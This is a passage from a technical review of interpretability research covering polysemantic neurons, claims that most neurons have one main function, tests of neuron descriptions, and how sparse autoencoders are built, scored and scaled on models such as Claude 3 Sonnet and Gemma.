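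The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into several neurons that detected dogs. They thought this was an example of superposition, and that the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons in a way that let later neurons recover it.

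Gurnee and colleagues similarly found a neuron in a Pythia language model that fired on six unrelated phrases. They also found that the model represented the compound "social security" through a combination of such neurons. For example, suppose one neuron fires on "social security" and "apple pie", and another on "social security" and "blood pressure". Either neuron alone leaves two possible phrases, but if both fire on the same token, the phrase must be "social security".

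Superposition seemed most common in Pythia's early layers. In toy models, it occurs with large weights and negative biases, and the first quarter of Pythia's MLP layers fitted that pattern much better than the rest. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to a single property, such as whether the text was Python code. They could not prove that these neurons responded to only one property, because a neuron may also respond to something that the test texts do not contain.

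Two attempts in 2023 to score how interpretable neurons are gave very low results. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* had a rater score neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. An OpenAI project used language models to explain neurons, and found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field then turned to sparse autoencoders.

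### The argument that networks are already clean

Cammarata now thinks that the circuit in which dog neurons also respond to cars was not superposition, because no later neuron recovers "car" from the dog neurons. Without such a neuron, there is no reason to think the network was storing "car" there. This removes a well-known piece of evidence for superposition, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like it. But a single circuit is little evidence of how common superposition is elsewhere.

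The retrained image models are stronger evidence. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons cannot have made the original layer so hard to interpret.

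Cammarata also trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. The smaller networks did not combine unrelated things in one neuron to save space. This doesn't establish that the same is true of language models, which have to represent names, phrases and facts as well as visible objects.

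Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models gain extra meanings by extending an existing one, which the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic, since "do it yourself" does not contain "iy". Observing the neuron during training shows that "diy" connects the two.

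If researchers looked only at the finished network, this explanation could fit almost any neuron, because a person can find some link between almost any two topics. They can test it with training records, since each new meaning should appear close to one the neuron already has. They can check this without knowing what the neuron will respond to later.

A neuron that responds to several related things could be the result of growth, superposition, or both. Related meanings alone are not evidence against superposition, because related words also ended up with overlapping directions in the autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained.

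### What the 90 percent figure counts

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend heavily on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broad a single job may be.

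A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Each neuron has one clear topic if we count only its strongest activations. If we include the weaker ones, we could say it has one broader topic or several related ones. Cammarata looked closely at small samples of strong activations and found that about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a looser standard than standing for one main thing.

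The result also depends on whether one counts poles or neurons. Each pole of a gated neuron can respond to its own pattern, so a neuron with two clean poles may still respond to two unrelated patterns. If 90 percent of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have two clean poles, and an unknown share of those would combine unrelated topics. This is one reason not to compare the 90 percent directly with the 1.7 percent from 2023. The two studies also used different models, tools and standards for interpretability.

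Mistakes in labelling can lower the figure as well as raise it. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions partly because the auditing tool looked only at the text before each token, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The labeller may also not know the concept. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a unit that tracks entropy. It becomes more active when a system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, so an observer who had never heard of entropy would conclude that it was polysemantic.

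A blind test could reduce the influence of these choices. Researchers could give raters the strong activations of single poles and artificial mixtures of strong activations from two poles, without saying which were which. If raters often found "one main job" in the mixtures too, their standard would be too loose. inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of the 90 percent figure but had not published it by the end of November 2026.

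### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

Tigges and colleagues tried to rely less on human judgments of whether the texts that activate a neuron are similar. For the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons caused an activation and which later neurons used the output. They grouped a neuron's activations by these small circuits and called each group a mode. Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way.

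Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. The others had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The number of modes depends on how different two circuits must be to count as separate, so counting modes still requires some judgment about what one thing is.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways:

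- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. Putting these estimates in place of an ablated neuron undid 73 percent of the damage that the test could have undone.
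- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive than it looks because random text is an easy comparison. The descriptions "French cooking" and "France" would both distinguish a recipe for coq au vin from a random passage, though only one of them may be right. Gurnee and colleagues described the same problem for probes in 2023. A probe trained to separate politicians' names from random words cannot show whether a neuron detects politicians or people in general, because random words rarely refer to people. To tell such descriptions apart, the comparison texts have to include some that fit only one of them.

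Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a neuron can score very well as a detector of a phrase without standing for that phrase. They used probes to look for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases, with 1,500 phrases from web text. The chosen neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the text that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained its phrase. For latents from a transcoder, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase for 75.6 percent of the phrases.

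Accuracy against random text is also a poor guide to how often a prediction would be right in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 percent of passages, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flagged passage in six would activate the neuron.

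The simulation test is more demanding because it requires an estimate of the activation's size on each token and checks whether that estimate restores the model's predictions. However, it covers only strong activations, and the 73 percent is a share of the ceiling on recovery rather than of the full increase in loss caused by ablation. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the ceiling were 0.008, the simulated neuron would recover about 0.006.

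If text written from a description of a neuron produces a record-high activation, that is good evidence that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, but not that the description is complete. For example, if a neuron responded to both French and dogs, a text full of dogs could set the record even if the description mentioned only dogs.

None of the three tests requires a neuron to have only one meaning. A description listing French, dogs and tax law could pass all of them if the neuron responded to exactly those things. The tests measure whether people can describe a neuron well enough to predict its activity, which may matter more in practice. The evidence for a single meaning comes from the modes.

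Neuron labels also need to be compared with labels for something that has no learned meaning. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. If the same agents could describe random directions almost as well as neurons, we would learn little from their descriptions about what is special about neurons.

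It is also unclear how well the descriptions fit unusual text. testingthewaters suggests trying them on nonsense, system prompts, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

The studies so far mostly examine what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also examined what a neuron contributes to the output when it fires. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

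The main example is the "John" neuron described earlier, which fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the Gospels. "John" is part of the answer to both, although a list of the prompts alone would make the neuron look polysemantic. The neuron works roughly like an "or", adding the same vector for either kind of prompt.

Many neurons could behave like this, because unrelated texts often have the same next word. For the same reason, a description based on the texts that activate a neuron can miss what the neuron does, as the automated one did here. Earlier layers have to distinguish the two contexts, and any later layer that depends on which John the text is about must get this information from elsewhere in the residual stream.

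The low rate follows partly from how an MLP layer works. A neuron's output vector v is fixed, so neither pole could add "John" in one context and "Paris" in another. The researchers had to find out whether v itself combines unrelated concepts. The architecture allows v to be a vector such as w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the direction for "John" and w₂ the direction for "Paris". The neuron would then push the model towards both names every time it fired.

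Shone and Dunlap interpreted the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, a linear map that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. The result depends on the accuracy of the lens, which might not clearly show a contribution that matches no word, such as a change in grammatical structure. The 1 percent is also a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so a mixed neuron that rarely fires would hardly affect it.

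A second experiment addressed an older worry that the meaning of a direction might change from layer to layer. If it did, a description of a neuron's output would be valid only in layers near that neuron. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes sense because all layers add to the same residual stream, and it means researchers can compare neurons in different layers by their output vectors.

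Whether the "John" neuron has one meaning depends on what someone wants to know. It is fair to describe it as having one meaning when explaining why the model answered "John". But the neuron is ambiguous when used to check whether a conversation is about cracking passwords, because it also fires on questions about the Bible. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained to detect it.

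### Facts and phrases that no single neuron represents

A network can have readable neurons and still represent many things only through combinations of them, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts. Their result shows that distributed facts can still be readable. But even with a description of every neuron, someone would still have to work out which combinations represent which facts.

The two-word phrases that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied are a similar case. Each phrase is rare, and there are far more phrases than neurons, so a network would be expected to represent each one with a combination of neurons, as Pythia does with "social security". In the dense models, almost no phrase had a neuron that fired most strongly on it. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, about 20 percent did. This fits the idea that networks use more specialized neurons when more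 neurons are available, though most of the phrases still had no neuron of their own.

These results limit what Cammarata's position implies, but they don't refute it. A neuron can have one main function even if not every concept has its own neuron, just as each letter has a fixed identity while words depend on combinations of letters. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents, so for some purposes the combinations of neurons are small enough to study.

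### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

Weak activations remain the main difficulty in describing single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a judge could tell apart the texts that activate different units in Gemma 3 4B. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the texts came only from the strongest activations of each pole, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. The neurons' weaker activations still formed several groups that each made sense, so they were not just noise.

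A single label for a polysemantic neuron has to be either incomplete or vague. For example, "things to do with travel" may fit every text that activates a neuron but be little help in predicting which travel texts will activate it. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes this criticism of automated descriptions in general, and instead uses several cooperating AI agents to explain polysemantic neurons.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split neurons using only their weights, without any text. Their method, ROTATE, multiplies one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, by the unembedding matrix U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If w strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest, the scores have high kurtosis, the measure of extreme values that also appeared in the threshold for sharing dimensions.

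High kurtosis seems to be a reasonable sign that a neuron stands for a single concept. Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that other researchers had already identified as promoting one concept each and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The typical single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length as w that has high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. It does this by minimising

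−λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Without the cosine term, the search could settle on any concept in the vocabulary, whether or not the neuron had anything to do with it. After finding one vector, which the paper calls a vocabulary channel, the method hides the tokens that contributed most to its kurtosis and searches again. It repeats this 50 times for each weight vector.

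Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of 100 neurons sampled from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote some texts that matched the description and some that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the matching texts. Between 46 and 71 percent of channels passed, depending on the layer. The pass rate was 33 to 49 percent when directions from sparse autoencoders replaced the channels, and 17 to 25 percent in a random comparison.

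The researchers also removed single channels from a neuron's weights, which weakened the neuron's response to texts that matched the channel but preserved its response to others. This is good evidence that the parts are real, because a neuron with one indivisible meaning should not lose its response to some topics and keep it for the rest.

However, the number of channels does not measure how many unrelated meanings a neuron has. The method runs 50 searches for every neuron, simple or complicated, and could put related variants such as "diy" and "do it yourself" in separate channels. In three of the four layers, around half of the channels failed the activation test, so many may not correspond to anything the neuron responds to. ROTATE also depends on the vocabulary, so it is less suited to concepts that a small set of tokens cannot express.

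The channels were still useful for describing neurons. When Avrahamy and colleagues combined the descriptions of a neuron's channels into one, the combined description won comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based mainly on the texts that activate the neuron most. Even if most neurons have one main function, descriptions based on their strongest activations can omit much of what they do.

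## How sparse autoencoders extract features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to estimate feature directions from a model's activations without deciding in advance which features to look for. Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most m directions in an m-dimensional space, so they cannot give every feature its own direction when features outnumber dimensions. An SAE can have many times more latents than dimensions, as long as only a few are active on each token.

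### From activations to latents and back

Researchers first choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream halfway through, and run the model on a large amount of text. They record the activation vector h for every token and divide all the vectors by one constant, so that similar training settings work at different layers. The model itself doesn't change.

The SAE converts h into latent activations zᵢ, then uses them to rebuild h:

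zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each latent has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ, and c is a constant vector. The encoder vector determines which activations turn the latent on. The latent adds its decoder vector to the reconstruction, so the decoder vector serves as the estimate of a feature's direction. Researchers also use the decoder vector to remove a latent's contribution from a model or add more of it.

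Training minimises the average over all tokens of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases the loss when latents are active, so most latents stay at zero on most tokens. Without this penalty, an SAE could reconstruct h perfectly with uninformative latents, such as a pair for each coordinate of h, one for its positive values and one for its negative values.

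The decoder vectors are kept at length 1. Otherwise, training could halve every zᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead prevents this by multiplying each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of dᵢ.

Neither term of the loss depends on what later layers do with h. So if removing a latent's contribution changes the model's output in the way the latent's description predicts, that is independent evidence that the model uses something like that latent.

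The encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, which is a weaker readout than a search for the sparsest set of features that explains an activation vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose this encoder partly because it was practical for billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a search might recover feature values that the model's own layers could not, whereas an SAE's encoder works much like an MLP layer. Shi and colleagues note that this second argument has not yet been tested empirically.

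### A worked example with three latents

The earlier colour example shows where the encoder succeeds and fails. Any two of its directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ have a dot product of −1/2. Suppose an SAE has learned these directions exactly, so that eᵢ = dᵢ = wᵢ, with every bias equal to −0.1 and c = 0.

For the input 0.8w₁, the three dot products are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. After the bias and the ReLU, the latents are (0.7, 0, 0). The correct latent is active, but its value is lower than the true 0.8, an error called shrinkage.

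The L1 penalty encourages this error. When only the first latent is active, the loss is (0.8 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 0.8 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the minimum is at z = 0.7, even though z = 0.8 would reconstruct the input exactly.

Interference also affects the input 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂. Its dot product with w₁ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and with w₂ it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After the bias, the latents are (0.4, 0.1, 0). The reconstruction error is 40 percent of the input's squared length, and most of it comes from interference rather than the bias.

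A search that minimised the same loss for this input would find (0.6, 0.4, 0). These values are still too low because of the penalty, but they are closer to the true values because the search adjusts both latents together.

An encoder vector that differs from the decoder vector can also help. For example, e₁ = (1, 0.58) has a dot product of 1 with w₁, 0 with w₂ and −1 with w₃. The second feature then no longer interferes with the first latent, but the first and third features would cancel out when they occur together. This encoder vector is useful if the first feature occurs with the second much more often than with the third.

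### Variants and the faults they repair

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains why shrinkage is hard to avoid with a ReLU encoder. The negative bias that removes false activations caused by interference also lowers the correct ones. A better encoder would separately determine whether a latent is active and how strongly.

Gated SAEs, an early solution to shrinkage, calculated which latents were active separately from how strongly they were active, and applied the sparsity penalty only to the first calculation. According to Shi and colleagues, they often needed about half as many active latents to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvement came from better directions, and a small part came from removing shrinkage.

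**TopK** replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit. It keeps the k largest latent activations on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. TopK removes the cause of shrinkage and lets researchers set the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it.

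Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead latents, which stop activating during training and then receive almost no signal to revive them. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died. They initialized each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With these changes, only 7 percent of latents in the largest SAE were dead.

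One drawback of TopK is that it allows the same number of latents on every token, although some tokens may involve more features than others. A variant called BatchTopK sets only the average number per token across a batch.

**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ. Values above it pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The loss penalises the number of active latents, often written L0, instead of the sum of their activations, so reducing an active latent's value no longer lowers the penalty unless the latent becomes inactive.

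This makes the thresholds difficult to train. On any finite set of tokens, a tiny change in a threshold usually turns no latent on or off, so the gradient of the penalty is zero. But the average penalty over all possible tokens does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from readings within a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold if, for those readings, turning the latent off would reduce the penalty more than it would increase the reconstruction error, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

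"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents. For a given number of active latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. But in human and automated evaluations of randomly chosen latents, all three types were similarly interpretable.

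The worked example shows which errors each method removes:

| Method | Latents for 0.8w₁ | Latents for 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| ReLU with bias −0.1 | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.1, 0) |
| TopK with one active latent | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.1 | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) |
| Search with λ = 0.2 | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |

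TopK and JumpReLU remove the shrinkage, but interference still affects the second input.

**Matryoshka SAEs** address a problem caused by rewarding sparsity. Using one latent for "French text about a dog" is sparser than using separate latents for "French" and "mentions a dog", so a wide SAE can learn many narrow latents. A general latent may then stop firing wherever a narrow one fires instead, which researchers call absorption.

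Bart Bussmann and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, arranged the latents in nested groups. For example, the first 1,000 latents might have to rebuild h on their own, then the first 4,000, then all 16,000, with the errors added together. Because the first group has to rebuild h without the narrow latents that come later, its latents have to stay general. In a test on Gemma 2 2B with latents for a word's first letter, this reduced the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. The nesting is the researchers' assumption about how features are organised, as Shi and colleagues point out, so general latents in the first group don't show that the model has the same hierarchy.

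**End-to-end SAEs** are trained to preserve the model's output. Ordinary SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, so they use latents on directions along which activations vary a lot between tokens, even if those directions have little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 latents around one such direction, while a version trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used two. However, SAEs trained only to preserve the output learned different latents in repeated training runs.

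### How researchers name and score latents

Training produces latents that have numbers but no names. To name one, a researcher or a language model usually reads the texts on which it is most active and describes what they have in common. As with neurons, reading only the strongest examples can miss other meanings, so Bricken and colleagues sampled texts from 11 equal intervals between zero and a latent's highest activation.

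A second language model can test the description by using it to predict how active the latent will be on new text. As with neurons, such tests may favour descriptions that are too broad. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" still scored well. The problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose latents tend to be more specific.

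Researchers can look directly for features they expect a model to have. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and found the single latent that best predicted each answer. Latents from TopK SAEs generally did better than those from ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than coordinates of the residual stream. This test depends on the researchers' ideas about which features a model should have.

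Other scores apply to the whole SAE. The simplest is the fraction of variance unexplained, the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average activation. A low value is not enough on its own because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token by having a separate latent for every possible vector.

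Researchers also replace h with ĥ while the model runs and measure how much the model's loss rises. They often report the result as

loss recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with ĥ) / (loss after ablation − original loss)

where "ablation" sets the whole activation to zero. This percentage can be flattering, because removing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2 percent, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place had only the loss expected of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

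To test one latent's effect, researchers subtract its contribution from h and see which predictions change. Gao and colleagues also measured whether this ablation affects only a few output tokens, as they would expect if the latent is specific. Allowing more latents to be active generally improved this score and the results on the 61 tasks, but made the latents harder to describe with simple token patterns.

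### The one-layer transformer of 2023

Bricken and colleagues first tried training models whose neurons were so rarely active that superposition could not occur, but the neurons remained polysemantic. A toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, shows why. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

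This argument is strongest when only one neuron can be active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues later obtained mostly interpretable neurons in a small model that allowed eight active neurons per layer, so sparse models may be more promising than the 2023 result suggested.

Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They used these vectors to train SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Their main analysis used an SAE with 4,096 latents, 168 of which never fired in a test on 100 million examples.

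One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic script accounted for 25 percent of tokens at the latent's weakest activations and 98 percent at activations above 5. The latent did not fire on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different latent fired.

Removing this latent's contribution made the model less likely to predict Arabic characters. When the researchers gave the model a list of numbers and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model produced text that fitted the Arabic-script description. No neuron was equivalent to the latent. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from different starting weights, had a very similar latent, and the two latents' activations had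 a correlation of 0.91.

The researchers chose this example because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically. To find out whether typical latents were as clear, one of them scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. In another test, a language model used each unit's description to judge which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

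Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of the transformer with randomly shuffled weights. Many of this SAE's latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. This suggests that the interpretable latents reflected something the transformer had learned, not only patterns in the text.

Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction recovered only 79 percent of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides. The largest SAE recovered 94.5 percent, but Bricken and colleagues warn that the remaining loss may involve a long tail of rare features, so each further improvement could require many more latents.

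### Up to 34 million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers did not know whether the method would work on a large model with many layers. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

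The share of dead (unused) latents was about 2 percent in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest therefore had roughly 12 million working latents.

The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. It responds more weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

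Another latent responded to errors in code. It fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also fired on division by zero. When the researchers set its activation to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the corrected code would have produced.

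In automated tests by Templeton and colleagues, 100 random latents were easier to describe and more specific than 100 random neurons. Most latents also differed from individual neurons. Of the latents sampled from the smallest SAE, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

These comparisons don't settle whether neurons are readable. Like the 2023 comparisons, they included weaker activations, and including those also put neurons at a disadvantage in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests.

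The largest SAE, with 34 million latents, still missed some concepts the model had learned. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the text. A concept had a 50 percent chance of having one if its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of working latents, or about once in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working latents to have the same chance.

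A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Several latents may also describe variants of the same feature. For both reasons, the number of latents is a poor estimate of the number of features in the model.

### Open suites of sparse autoencoders

Claude and GPT-4 are closed models, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on them. In 2024, Google DeepMind made the method widely available by releasing Gemma Scope, a suite of more than 400 SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. Training the suite took over 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3, according to Shi and colleagues.

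In *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to *Gemma Scope*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, but four layers of each model also have residual stream SAEs with up to a million. The targets for the average number of active latents range from 10 to 150. Each SAE also has a second version, trained further on conversations for the chat-tuned model. The suite also includes transcoders.

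The training combines several of the fixes described above. The SAEs use Matryoshka groups, and the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the actual and target numbers of active latents, so researchers can choose the target in advance. An extra penalty on latents that fire often can eliminate those that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few SAEs to preserve the model's output.

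In their automated tests, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to pick out the passages on which the latent fired. Rarer latents scored slightly better. SAEs with more latents, or more of them active, reconstructed activations more accurately, but their scores changed little. McDougall and colleagues caution that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team also said it had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The Gemma Scope 2 suite is mainly meant for studying models' behaviour.

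Researchers can look up latents on the public website Neuronpedia without training their own SAEs. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists additions for Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in November 2025, Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026, and more SAEs in May and June 2026.

### Neurons and learned directions in a human study

Most comparisons between latents and neurons use language models or a few researchers as judges. For *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) instead recruited 481 participants online and analysed the answers of the 392 who met their quality criteria. The study began with 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

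For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and broke down the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either the neuron or the direction, and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine.

| Experiment | Learned directions | Neurons |
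|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 83.5% correct | 78.8% correct |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 85.1% correct | 76.2% correct |
| VGG16, matched categories | 81.5% correct | 77.1% correct |

In the original test, participants could succeed without knowing what the neuron responded to. For example, if all the contrasting images showed monkeys, they could choose the image without one. In the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues took the contrasting images from categories similar to those of the strongly activating ones. They found that this only partly solved the problem, but in ResNet50 the advantage of the learned directions grew from about 5 to 9 percentage points.

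People also found directions from deeper layers easier to recognise, but neurons showed no clear trend with depth. The ResNet50 classifier was easier to interpret than the VGG16 classifier when the researchers used learned directions, but the difference disappeared when they used neurons.

The study is good evidence that learned directions can be easier for people to recognise than neurons, but only indirect evidence about SAEs in transformers. Both classifiers are convolutional networks, and the directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations by adding directions with no negative entries. Colin and colleagues also looked for directions among images chosen to suit each neuron, so they tested one prominent direction per neuron instead of a random sample from a dictionary for the whole layer. Participants also did fairly well with neurons, answering correctly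 more than three quarters of the time when chance was 50 percent, although the test used only the images that activated each neuron most.

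## Where sparse autoencoders fail to recover a model's features

An SAE can miss a model's features for two reasons. Its training may favour latents that don't match the features, which is a fault in the SAE. Or the features may not be directions that are active only a few at a time, in which case the usual idea of a feature needs revising. Toy data help researchers tell these cases apart, because they know the features in advance.

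### One feature, many latents

When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, several narrow latents often replace a general one, an effect called splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured it with a spelling task. They trained linear probes to predict a token's first letter from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then looked for Gemma Scope latents that detected the same letters. In one SAE, one latent responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L".

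They counted a split when adding another latent to a probe raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that start with the letter) and recall (the share of tokens starting with the letter that get flagged). *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE that learns a hierarchy of latents, uses the same threshold.

Splitting "l" from "L" is harmless, and the model may well make the same distinction. But the training objective can also favour splits that correspond to nothing in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. For every sparsity penalty up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The extra latents can capture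 some of each point's position within its cloud while few of them are active.

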